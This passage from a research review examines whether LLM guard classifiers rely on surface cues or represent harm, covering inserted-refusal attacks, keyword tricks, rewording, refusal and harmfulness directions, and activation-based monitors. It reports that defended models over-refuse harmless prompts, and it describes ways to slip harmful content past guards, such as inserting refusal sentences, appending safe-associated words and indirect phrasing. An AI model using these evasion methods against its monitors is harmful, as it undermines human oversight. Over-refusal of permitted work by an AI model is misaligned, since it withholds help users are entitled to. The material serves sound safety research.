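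The first two terms measure how far each branch is from its target outputs, and the last penalizes assigning many components to the complementary branch. (For GuardReasoner, the researchers instead contrasted a refusal that flipped the verdict with one that did not, because its written reasoning would otherwise have differed too much.) The researchers then permanently set the weights of the components in the complementary branch to zero, which removed between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components, depending on the guard.

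They did this for the seven guards not trained on Aegis2.0 data. On WildGuard's test set, the average flip rate for refusals at the start of replies fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and WildGuard's own rate fell from 37.72% to 2.85%. The gates had been trained only on refusals at the start, but the average flip rate also fell from 7.66% to 2.28% for refusals in the middle and from 12.17% to 2.82% for those at the end. On BeaverTails, which was not used in the training, the rate for refusals at the start fell from 17.00% to 4.00%. The same components therefore seem to produce much of the effect wherever the refusal appears in the reply.

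Except in GuardReasoner, the retained branch was never trained on harmful replies with an inserted refusal and the correct label, so most of this improvement can't come from the guards having learned the right answer to such replies. But closing gates could make a guard more likely to label any reply harmful, which would reduce flips without removing a shortcut. That probably happened in LlamaGuard3 1B. Its recall rose from 64.18% to 77.30% while its F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged replies that are harmful), fell slightly. Those figures imply that precision dropped from about 70% to 56%. The Qwen3Guard models are better evidence that closing gates removed a shortcut. The smaller one's recall fell by 3.20 points and the larger one's rose by about one, yet their flip rates dropped to 0.35% and 0.00%.

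With the gates, the guards could still recognize genuine refusals, and inserted ones changed their labels less often. Five of the seven guards also label replies as refusals or compliance. On unaltered replies, these five recognized 98.88% of genuine refusals on average without the gates and 96.89% with them. The share of harmful replies that at least one inserted refusal switched from "compliance" to "refusal" fell from 25.27% to 7.66%.

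The influence of refusals on the harm verdict is thus partly separable from the recognition of refusals. How separable the two are in the original guard is uncertain, because the training explicitly rewarded gates that preserved refusal recognition. The result shows that such a division of components exists, but not that the guard has two distinct mechanisms. Gating only neurons in WildGuard eliminated flips at the start but reduced recall from 67.38% to 30.14%. Gating only heads left recall intact but the flip rate at 16.01%. The good result required gating both, with 0.5% of the heads and 8.6% of the neurons switched off.

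### Keywords in prompts

Refusals appear in replies. For prompts, the case for surface cues rests on individual words. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, ranked the words in two guards' training data by local mutual information (LMI), which is PMI multiplied by how often the word and the label occur together:

LMI(word, label) = p(word, label) × log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

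The multiplication keeps rare words from dominating. In the earlier invented set of 1,000 texts, the word found in 48 unsafe texts and 2 safe ones has an LMI of 0.048 × 0.94, or about 0.045 bits. A word found in only two texts, both unsafe, has a higher PMI but an LMI of 0.002 bits.

In WildGuard's training data, the items most strongly tied to the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Harmful prompts more often began with commands such as "Write" or "Create". The prompts were generated with harmless requests phrased as questions and harmful ones as orders, so these words reflect that phrasing rather than any danger in the request.

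Tasawong and colleagues then built prompts from randomly chosen harm-associated words. WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard generally flagged these more often than prompts built from random vocabulary, and more often as the number of words grew. The researchers also appended safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts, of which WildGuard accepted 20 and NemoGuard 135. Based on their ordinary recall on that test set, WildGuard would have missed about 5 anyway and NemoGuard about 40, so the added words got roughly 2% of the prompts past WildGuard and 14% past NemoGuard. NemoGuard was trained on Aegis2.0, the dataset associated with resistance to inserted refusals, so protection against one cue evidently doesn't extend to others.

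Neither test is very close to ordinary use, and a list of disconnected words isn't clearly safe or harmful. A comparison using ordinary prompts from six test sets is more informative. The table gives the average shares of words associated with the safe and harmful labels, in that order, and WildGuard's performance.

| Test set | Words in safe prompts (safe / harmful) | Precision | Words in harmful prompts (safe / harmful) | Recall |
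|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% / 27.6% | 92.6% | 10.6% / 34.7% | 85.1% |
| ORBench | 14.6% / 29.8% | 39.9% | 18.4% / 28.3% | 99.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% / 26.3% | 58.2% | 7.4% / 24.7% | 95.8% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% / 23.8% | 57.4% | 8.5% / 30.5% | 91.2% |
| XSTest | 29.4% / 13.2% | 98.4% | 36.2% / 13.5% | 91.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% / 31.2% | 68.8% | 2.5% / 34.3% | 99.0% |

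In WildGuard's training data, safe prompts averaged 33.0% safe-associated words and 16.5% harm-associated ones. WildGuard's precision is highest on XSTest, whose safe prompts have a similar mix. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the guard performs well when keywords match its training data and badly otherwise.

Two results in the same table count against that conclusion. XSTest's harmful prompts have even more safe-associated words than the safe prompts in training, so a guard that mainly counted keywords would miss most of them, but WildGuard caught 91.5%. In WildGuardTest, safe prompts contain more harm-associated than safe-associated words, yet precision is still 92.6%, though precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a test set contains. Rao and colleagues had also modelled some of WildGuard's harmless training prompts on XSTest's categories, which is another reason for its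 good result there. Keywords have some influence on WildGuard's verdicts but can't account for most of them.

Tasawong and colleagues also estimated what would happen without the keywords, using a method called counterfactual inference. They shuffled the words of each prompt, on the assumption that this destroys the meaning and leaves only the keywords, and subtracted part of the guard's response to the shuffled version:

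corrected score = f(X) − α × λ × f(shuffled X)

Here f is the guard's raw score, α sets the strength of the correction, and λ reflects the share of words tied to the label. Suppose scores above 0 count as harmful, and a harmless prompt scores 0.4 while its shuffled version scores 1.5. With α = 1 and λ = 0.3, the corrected score is 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05, and the guard no longer flags the prompt.

At full strength, correcting for harm-associated words raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-associated words raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%. The best F1 at any setting was 80.8, up from 79.6 without correction. If keywords were the main source of error, removing their influence ought to have helped more. But the gain may also be small because shuffling leaves much of the meaning in place. A reader could still guess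 the subject of a request for a bomb recipe from its shuffled words, and the correction subtracts that legitimate evidence too.

### Other classifiers and other wordings

Prompt-injection defences, a related kind of system, show stronger keyword effects. They try to detect instructions that an attacker has hidden in text, such as an order to ignore the user. *InjecGuard* (2024) reports that these detectors learn to base their verdicts directly on certain words. One leading detector put excessive attention on the word "ignore" and rejected a harmless sentence that contained it. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) inserted single words common in attacks into harmless prompts and found that false refusals rose by up to 50%. Technical terms of similar length and grammatical role had no such effect.

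A question's position in the prompt also affected whether models refused it. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions into one prompt. A Llama 3 model trained with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without the defence, the rates were 0.5% and 4%. In the training data, attacks often come late in the prompt, so the model may have learned to treat a late position as a sign of attack.

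Guards trained to detect harm do better on prompts of this type. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false positive rates on harmless prompts that contain three words typical of injection attacks. WildGuard flagged 2.65% of them (three prompts), Qwen3Guard 3.54% (four prompts), and IBM's Granite guard 10.62%, while Google's ShieldGemma flagged none. These results are evidence against simple keyword matching, but only weak evidence, because words that suggest injection do not necessarily suggest harm.

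Rewording a whole reply is a broader test than adding a word. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model paraphrase replies and then tested six guards on the results. At least one paraphrase changed the label for under 1% of the replies a guard had confidently called safe, but for between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently called unsafe. The higher figures may overstate how much the guards depend on wording, because the same small model wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the meaning, and a paraphrase of an abusive remark can easily come out milder. Rates such as 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest that few replies were in the confidently unsafe group.

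One guard model gave a safety score of 0.98 to an apology for not answering, but 0.41 to a sentence declining to take part in unsafe conversations. Both are harmless refusals, yet the second counted as unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos reduced such inconsistencies by training each guard to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score. For the larger LlamaGuard3, the average rate of label changes fell from 44.53% to 24.66%, and accuracy on a separate test rose by about two points. But when they rewrote replies in unfamiliar styles such as legalese and pirate talk, the trained guard changed fewer of its unsafe verdicts and more of its safe ones (10.04%, up from 6.47%).

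Language models can be sensitive to refusals without being trained on a guard's data. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 general language models on pairs of replies that were identical except that one began with an apologetic refusal. The models were asked which reply was safer, and the correct answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the reply with the apology more often than the one without it, by 97 percentage points. Command R Plus was nearly neutral at −2, and Command R preferred the reply without the apology, at −49. Larger models were not reliably better. The test magnifies small preferences because the replies are otherwise identical. When the replies came from two different models, adding the apology to one side shifted the overall result by at most 15 points.

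### Is a refusal only wording?

Inserted refusals are the best evidence for the surface-cue view, but a refusal isn't a surface cue in the way a question mark is. In ordinary replies, a refusal is good evidence that no harmful help follows, so a guard that gives it weight is using meaningful information. The guard errs when the rest of the reply contradicts the refusal.

Feng and colleagues built up the sentences piece by piece and tested each stage on WildGuard to find out whether the guard responds to the refusal or to its words. The closing words, which mention fulfilling a request but contain no refusal, flipped no verdicts. The opening statement of inability flipped the verdict on 4.63% of harmful replies, a longer fragment 9.96% and the complete sentence 21.35%. The closing words had no effect alone but a large effect after the opening, which a simple keyword count would not produce.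 Feng and colleagues infer that WildGuard responds to how completely the sentence expresses a refusal.

Other WildGuard results suggest that wording matters. Putting an apology before the complete refusal raised the flip rate from 21.35% to 37.72%, though an apology makes the refusal politer and no more definite. Across six complete refusals with different phrasing, WildGuard's flip rate ranged from 7.12% to 37.72%. If only the act of refusing mattered, the six should have worked about equally well, as they nearly did on LlamaGuard3 1B, where the range was 15.96% to 19.50%. WildGuard may therefore depend more than LlamaGuard3 1B on phrases that resemble its training data.

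The guards' refusal labels provide another check. If an inserted sentence changes the harm verdict because the guard classifies the whole reply as a refusal, the refusal label should change too. In WildGuard, the refusal label could directly influence the harm verdict, because the model writes the refusal label first and its training data contained no refusals labeled harmful. The table shows how often each label changed, averaged over the three refusals, and how often both changed together.

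| Guard | Harm label flipped | Refusal label flipped | Refusal label also flipped, among harm flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 26.45% | 33.33% | 61.6% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 13.52% | 17.51% | 65.5% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 9.94% | 9.57% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 6.97% | 10.71% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 3.07% | 9.94% | 18.6% |

The harm and refusal labels change together more often than chance would predict, but the refusal label stayed the same in over a third of WildGuard's harm flips and about four-fifths of Qwen3Guard 8B's. These figures may somewhat understate the overlap, because a reply that the guard already labeled a refusal could not change to one. Mistaking the whole reply for a refusal therefore explains only some of the errors.

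The remaining flips do not prove that the guard was responding to wording alone, because a single meaningful feature could drive both the harm and refusal labels and still flip only the harm label. For example, an inserted sentence might raise an internal measure of refusal from 0 to 0.6, which would flip the harm label if its threshold were 0.5 but not the refusal label if its threshold were 0.8. A guard that had only learned to associate certain phrases with "unharmful" could produce the same pattern. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring harm and refusal separately in a model's activations.

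## The view that models represent harm itself

Harm and refusal are hard to measure separately because a well-trained chat model nearly always refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Researchers who hold that models represent harm itself need a signal that tracks whether a request is harmful, even when the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The signal also has to persist when the request is reworded. They have good evidence that a signal can track harm separately from refusal, but much less that it persists across rewordings.

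### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the two mean activations at every layer and at several token positions. The positions were those of the template tokens that come after the user's instruction and introduce the model's reply. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens would give 160 candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues tried each candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept the one that best controlled refusal, meaning that adding it caused refusals, removing it prevented them, and the model otherwise behaved much as before. (Later work disputes that refusal has only one direction.)

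They then added the chosen direction at the layer it came from, at every token, while the models processed 100 harmless instructions. The models began to refuse these instructions. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga can be dangerous.

That reply has two possible explanations. The direction may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, which led to the refusal. Or it may have triggered the refusal directly, and the model then produced the sort of reason that usually accompanies refusals in its training data. The computation that produced the direction can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose each prompt has one number for harm and one for refusal. Harmful instructions that the model refuses are at (1, 1), and harmless ones that it answers are at (0, 0). The difference between the means is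 (1, 1), an equal mixture of harm and refusal, and more examples of the same two kinds would give the same result. The selection step doesn't separate them either, because it scored the candidates on refusals. Separating harm from refusal requires harmful prompts that the model answers, at (1, 0), and harmless prompts that it refuses, at (0, 1).

### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected prompts of both these kinds, all plain instructions without jailbreaks. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the instruction were missing. This suggested that refusal forms at those tokens, after the model has processed the request. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, including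 the template.

At each position, refused harmful prompts formed one cluster and answered harmless prompts formed another. The question was which cluster the exceptions would fall in. One way to measure this is

s = cos(h, centre of refused harmful prompts) − cos(h, centre of answered harmless prompts)

Here h is the activation for the new prompt, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a made-up example with centres at (1, 0) for refused harmful prompts and (0, 1) for answered harmless ones, an activation of (3, 1) has similarities of 0.95 and 0.32 to them, so s is 0.63 and the prompt belongs with the harmful ones.

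At the last token of the instruction, the exceptions clustered by whether the prompt was harmful. Harmful prompts that the model had answered were closer to the other harmful prompts, and harmless prompts that it had refused were closer to the other harmless ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, the exceptions clustered by whether the model had answered or refused. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens, but only the last instruction token separated both kinds of exception by harm in every model.

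They acknowledge that the activations at the later position might still represent harm, but incorrectly, so that the model answers some harmful requests because it has misjudged them. Clustering can't rule out this explanation.

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the last instruction token. Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2 its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is only about 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. But a large angle is weak evidence that two directions represent different concepts. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), two directions computed from the same prompts at the same layer were 73 degrees apart on average. One came from the last token, and the other from the highest value each activation reached anywhere in the prompt.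 Each direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to the other's measurements, with an AUROC of about 0.91 or more. Two directions can therefore be far apart just because researchers measured them differently. Steering is a better test because it shows what each direction does.

### Asking the model about harm

Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so refusals alone aren't enough to distinguish them. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues devised the reply inversion task. Each prompt contains a user's request, a question about whether it could cause harm, and an instruction to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pattern, in which the model agrees to harmless requests and refuses harmful ones. A direction that represents harm should make "Certainly" more likely, while one that only produces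 refusal wording should make "No" more likely.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

| The user wants to make | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The bomb example with the refusal direction added is the most informative. The model switches from "Certainly" to "No", which is the wrong answer about a bomb but resembles a refusal. If the direction made requests seem more harmful, the model would have kept answering "Certainly". The cake example is weaker evidence about the refusal direction because the model would have answered "No" without steering.

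The harmfulness direction makes the model refuse ordinary harmless requests and also makes it answer "Certainly". A general push towards refusal would explain only the first effect, and a general push towards agreement only the second. Both follow if the direction makes the model represent requests as more harmful, and they are hard to explain otherwise.

One reader objected that "No" is an answer to the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer it. In a reply accompanying *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers accept the distinction and suggest that the refusal direction may be shallow, mostly producing words that mean refusal in context. This makes the refusal direction an even poorer candidate for a representation of harm, though it does not show where a model represents the decision to decline.

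The inversion task is good evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the harmfulness direction depends on wording. That direction is still a difference between two averages, so it may include bluntness as well as harm.

### Models that do not refuse

If models represent harm separately from refusal, harm should remain detectable in a model that does not refuse. Llorente-Saguer tested 12 small models from four families. Each family had a base model with no chat or safety training, a normal chat model, and a modified chat model from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts reached an average AUROC of 0.982, with 79.7% recall at a 1% false positive rate. The modified models matched the normal chat models to within 0.003 AUROC.

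The base models are even better evidence, because nobody had trained them to refuse. In each family, the AUROCs of the three versions differed by at most 0.013. Llorente-Saguer also took a simpler direction, the difference between two means, from each base model and applied it to the chat version. In three families, this gave an AUROC at most 0.010 lower than a direction computed in the chat model itself. The exception was Google's Gemma 3, where chat training had turned the direction by 73 degrees. At a 1% false positive rate, the base model's direction caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts, but the chat model's own direction caught 75.1%, so the information was still there in a different direction.

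A signal can be present in a base model without having much effect on what a chat model does. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* compares directions taken from different stages of one model's training. Directions from late in pretraining, when the model was only learning to predict text, had a modest effect on the finished chat model, while directions from later stages were much more effective. This is consistent with the view that models learn to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary text, and chat training then makes their behaviour depend on that distinction.

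Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to accept harmful instructions. They report that the models' behaviour changed but the internal harm signal remained largely the same. They also found that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does. That is plausible if the harmfulness direction represents the content of a request and the refusal direction represents a response shared across categories. It would also happen if the harmfulness direction partly represented the vocabulary of each category.

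### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues used these clusters to build the original version of Latent Guard, the monitor that Karne later rebuilt. They compared it with Meta's LlamaGuard3 on prompts that the chat model had failed to refuse, including persuasion prompts, which add arguments for helping to a harmful request. On persuasion prompts that worked on Qwen2, Latent Guard's accuracy was 75% and LlamaGuard3's was 17.8%.

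This is one of the better results for the view that models represent harm itself. The persuasive wording had stopped the model from refusing, yet Latent Guard still classified three out of four requests as harmful from the model's activations. But all the persuasion prompts were harmful, so accuracy here is just recall, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, so it doesn't simply flag everything.

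The order of the two monitors reversed on more direct requests. Llorente-Saguer tested both on three standard sets of harmful prompts, along with harmless prompts, some ordinary and some that looked harmful. At a 1% false positive rate, Latent Guard caught 57.6% of the harmful prompts, LlamaGuard3 93.2% and WildGuard 99.6%. The comparison may be unfair to Latent Guard, because it depends on the quality of the model whose activations it uses, and the main models in that research had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Still, Latent Guard's advantage seems limited to particular kinds of attack.

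### Attention heads that still respond under attack

Jailbreaks are another way to separate harm from refusal, because a successful one makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts suppressed the refusal signal, but the harm signal stayed high for some prompts. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) searched Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B for the attention heads involved.

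They began with about 10,000 attack prompts and kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the attack version. This left 176 pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2. For each head, they measured how strongly its output near the end of the prompt contributed to the refusal direction in a middle layer. They then compared the distributions of these scores for different kinds of prompt with the overlap coefficient:

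OVL = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

The coefficient is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they share no values. Yin and colleagues first selected the heads whose scores for harmless and plain harmful prompts overlapped by less than 0.5. They then sorted those heads by how the attacks affected them.

| Heads | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All heads analysed | 416 | 480 |
| Distinguish harmful from harmless, little change under attack | 80 | 43 |
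| Distinguish them, weaker under attack | 21 | 20 |
| Distinguish them, stronger under attack | 17 | 19 |

Attacks weakened only 21 of the 118 heads that distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in Llama 3, and 20 of 82 in Llama 2. Most of the weakened heads were in the first four layers. The heads that responded more strongly were mainly in layers 5 to 12, and Yin and colleagues treat them as an important source of the harm signal that remains during a successful attack.

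Under attack, average activation in the middle layers was about 56% of its level for plain harmful requests in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3. Suppressing the stronger heads while the models processed attack prompts lowered this remaining activation by 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3. These heads therefore contribute to the signal, but most of what remains under attack must come from elsewhere. Suppressing randomly chosen heads for comparison would show how specific the drop is to these heads.

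The researchers also divided each head's score into contributions from the words of the request and from the attack template around it. The weakened and strengthened heads responded similarly to the request but differently to the template, which had a median contribution of about −1.5 standard deviations in the weakened heads and +1.5 in the strengthened ones. Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks bypass the harm signal without erasing it. But a head that becomes more active because of the template may be detecting the template. Jailbreaks have a recognisable style, and putting harmless requests into the same templates would show whether these heads respond to the style or to the harm. The scores also measure contributions to the refusal direction, which, on Zhao and colleagues' evidence, is distinct from harm. The 80 and 43 heads that changed little under attack are better evidence that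 the harm signal survives, although the caveat about the refusal direction applies to them too.

Yin and colleagues then built a detector that needs no training beyond choosing its components and threshold. It uses a broad set of components whose activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts, and flags a prompt when the strongest of them are active enough. They tested it on ten datasets using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. With Llama 3 8B it scored 0.888, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, 0.877 for Qwen3Guard and 0.599 for LlamaGuard3. With the six other models it scored between 0.752 and 0.860, below WildGuard and Qwen3Guard.

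Comparing the detectors with the models' own refusals gives better evidence of what the models represent. When each refusal was counted as a "harmful" verdict, Qwen 7B scored 0.506, while the detector reading its activations scored 0.860. On SALAD-Bench, which contains attack prompts, Gemma 2B scored 0.270 and its detector scored 0.976. These models hold information that distinguishes many of the harmful prompts they go on to answer.

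### Combining many layers

A detector that uses one position in one layer may miss information held elsewhere. SIREN, the detector by Jiao and colleagues that uses an ordinary model's activations, combines all the layers. It first averages each layer's activations over every token in the text and trains a linear probe on the averages. A penalty on large weights pushes most of them towards zero, and SIREN keeps only the neurons with the largest remaining weights. In one version for Llama 3.2 1B, this meant 571 of 32,706 neurons. Each layer then gets a weight based on how well its own probe performed:

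layer weight = (this layer's F1 − lowest F1) / (highest F1 − lowest F1)

If three layers have F1 scores of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, their weights are 0, 0.5 and 1. A small neural network combines the weighted neurons into a verdict.

Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models fine-tuned from the same underlying models. The table shows average macro-F1 over seven test sets, as percentages.

| Underlying model | SIREN | Guard model |
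|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 (LlamaGuard3) |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.7 | 83.4 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 (LlamaGuard3) |

SIREN learned from the training portions of all seven datasets, so it could pick up each dataset's definition of harm. The guard models may not have had that advantage, so these results don't show that activations contain a more general notion of harm than a guard model does.

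The Think dataset is a better test because SIREN had not trained on it. It contains reasoning that three models wrote in response to harmful prompts, and human annotators labelled that reasoning for safety. SIREN outperformed the guards on all three models' reasoning, by an average of 11.2 points among the largest versions, while the smallest LlamaGuard3 did no better than chance. Safe and unsafe examples both respond to harmful prompts, so recognising a dangerous subject would not be enough to tell them apart. But safe reasoning about a harmful prompt probably often includes a statement that the model should decline, and a detector could learn to look for that.

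Single-layer probes on Qwen3 4B did best in the middle layers, with an average F1 of about 79%, and worse at the final layer. This agrees with other evidence that the middle layers contain most of the information about meaning. But the probes were trained on the same datasets, so the result doesn't show that this information is about harm rather than features that accompany it.

### Following harm through the layers

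HERALD, a detector from *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), uses the way a harm score changes from one layer to the next. It finds a separate direction for each layer with linear discriminant analysis:

v ∝ S⁻¹ × (mean of harmful prompts − mean of harmless prompts)

S measures how much activations vary among prompts with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to activations that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. If two uncorrelated activations each differ by 2 between the class means but have variances of 1 and 4 within each class, they get weights of 2 and 0.5.

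The harm score at each layer is the cosine similarity between this direction and the activation at the prompt's last token. The scores for harmful prompts tend to rise through the layers, while those for harmless prompts stay flat or fluctuate. HERALD summarises the sequence in seven numbers: the final score, the average, the total rise, the curvature, the share of steps that go up, the first layer where the score passes a threshold, and the score at that layer. For example, the sequences 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, 0, −0.1, 0.4 end at the same score, but all three steps go up in the first and only one does in the second. A tiny neural network uses the seven numbers to classify the prompt as harmful or harmless.

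The table shows macro-F1 on eight datasets and on WildJailbreak, the set with the most elaborate attacks. HERALD was trained on WildGuardMix, the same data used to train WildGuard.

| Detector | Average | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| HERALD on OLMo2 7B | 89.3 | 98.4 |
| HERALD on Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 95.8 |
| HERALD on Mistral 7B | 86.3 | 94.3 |
| HERALD on Qwen3 8B | 84.7 | 92.1 |
| LlamaGuard3 8B | 87.8 | 96.4 |
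| ShieldGemma 2 | 84.4 | 96.9 |

Mohammad and Bayazıt state that HERALD beats every guard on WildJailbreak whichever model it uses, but their figures show this only for OLMo2. WildJailbreak also shares source material with WildGuardMix. On 412 prompts chosen for low overlap with the training data, HERALD on OLMo2 scored 95.7 and LlamaGuard3 scored 94.8. The guards' scores are also uncertain, since Yin and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.679 for LlamaGuard3 on WildJailbreak, far below the 96.4 that Mohammad and Bayazıt give. Comparisons between these detectors and guard models therefore need caution.

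The shape of the sequence adds fairly little. With OLMo2, the final score alone gives an average F1 of 87.8, only 1.5 points below the full detector, and an F1 of 96.3 on WildJailbreak. The results by category are also hard to reconcile with the proposed explanation that jailbreaks conceal their purpose and the model works it out gradually. In Llama 3.1, the harm score passes the threshold at layer 7.4 on average for jailbreaks and layer 14.2 for direct harmful requests, but a concealed purpose should show up later than an open one. Mohammad and Bayazıt describe the early layers as processing surface form, so the early response may be to the style of jailbreaks.

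They also tested whether the direction affects behaviour. Removing it from one middle layer of Llama 3.1 reduced refusals of jailbreak prompts from 94.5% to 61.0%, while removing it from an early or a late layer left refusals at 88% or more. The model therefore uses something along this direction. But the experiment counted refusals, so, like Arditi and colleagues' work, it can't show whether the direction represents harm.

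### Does the signal survive rewording?

Most of these results compare harmful prompts from one source with harmless prompts from another, and such sources differ in style as well as harm. Llorente-Saguer found an extreme case. Every prompt in AdvBench, a common set of harmful instructions, ends with a full stop, while only 0.1% of those in Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, end with punctuation. Checking only the final punctuation separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99, better than the average for the directions found in activations. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before running the experiments. Arditi and colleagues drew some of their harmful instructions from AdvBench and all their harmless ones from Alpaca.

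Even without punctuation, a direction learned from AdvBench and Alpaca transferred to other datasets. It separated the harmful prompts in HarmBench and JailbreakBench from Alpaca's prompts with AUROCs of about 0.96. It also separated them from XSTest's harmless prompts, which were written to resemble harmful ones, with AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.975. A detector that relied only on alarming words should have had trouble with XSTest. Oddly, though, the lookalikes were slightly easier to separate than ordinary instructions. Tasawong and colleagues found that XSTest's harmless prompts contain many words typical of questions, so their question form may have made them easier to separate.

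Two control experiments for HERALD show how much style can contribute to the detector's score. With Llama 3.1, the detector's average F1 was 86.3. It was still 77.2 when Mohammad and Bayazıt replaced the learned directions with random ones, and 80.6 when they used the first token instead of the last. Attention heads cannot draw on later tokens, so the first token carries no information about the rest of the request. The opening word probably often predicts the label, for example when harmful prompts begin with commands and harmless ones with question words. A high score on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a model represents harm.

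Experiments that keep the request fixed are more informative. Yin and colleagues used pairs containing the same request with and without an attack. Mohammad and Bayazıt appended harmless text to jailbreak prompts, and 200 extra tokens lowered HERALD's F1 from 86.3 to 81.5. In both cases the signal largely survived. But padding and many attack templates leave the request's original words in place, so a detector that responded to those words would still work.

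Separating the effect of harm from the effect of wording requires rewording the request itself. The persuasion prompts come closest to doing this, and Latent Guard's 75% recall on them is the best evidence here that a harm signal can persist through a change of wording. They are an imperfect test because an argument for helping can also change the apparent purpose of a request. Mohammad and Bayazıt state that HERALD's rising pattern is stable across paraphrases but give no figures. When Karne reworded harmful requests without changing their aim, Latent Guard flagged 87% of the blunt versions but only 44% of the indirect ones.

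## The view that harm is represented but mixed with wording

Latent Guard's results on reworded requests don't quite fit either of the views so far. A monitor that measured only harm should have scored the blunt and indirect versions about the same, and its flag rate halved. One that only detected blunt wording should have flagged hardly any indirect versions, and it flagged 44% of them at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts. The third view is that classifiers respond to what a request means, but their measure of harm also rises with how plainly the request is put. As a simple sum:

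score = a × harm + b × explicitness

On the mixed view, a classifier's score depends on both a request's harm, with weight a, and its explicitness, with weight b. If classifiers rely on surface cues, a is close to 0, and if they represent harm itself, b is close to 0. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and a threshold of 4, a request with a harm value of 3 scores 5 when it is blunt (explicitness 4) and 3 when it is indirect (explicitness 0), so the classifier flags only the blunt version. A blunt but harmless request scores 2 and passes. A classifier like this would do well on any test in which the harmful prompts are plainly worded.

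### One request at three levels

To measure the effect of explicitness, Karne took 714 harmful requests from three public sets (Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) and prepared each at three levels. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it in neutral words, and the blunt version names the harm outright. Each original request was kept as the version for its own level, and a language model wrote the other two. Sixty-seven requests dropped out, including 29, mostly about biology, that the model refused to rewrite. Of the remaining 647 originals, 335 were blunt, 298 were direct and only 14 were indirect, so these test sets provide very little evidence about indirect requests.

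Two language models rated the explicitness of each version from 1 to 10. Karne accepted a set of three only if the average rating rose by at least two points at each step and both models agreed that all the versions asked for the same thing. Two people then checked 100 sets. They judged that the request stayed the same in 97% and 100% of sets, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they reproduced the full order in only 38% and 33%, where guessing would give 17%, mostly because they ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The contrast between indirect wording and the rest is therefore better supported than the one between direct and blunt. Length doesn't follow the same order. The median was 46 tokens for indirect versions, 20 for direct and 32 for blunt.

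Gemma-4-31B, the target model, answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct and 12 of the blunt. A second model, Qwen3-32B, answered 482 of the indirect versions, 114 of the direct and 27 of the blunt.

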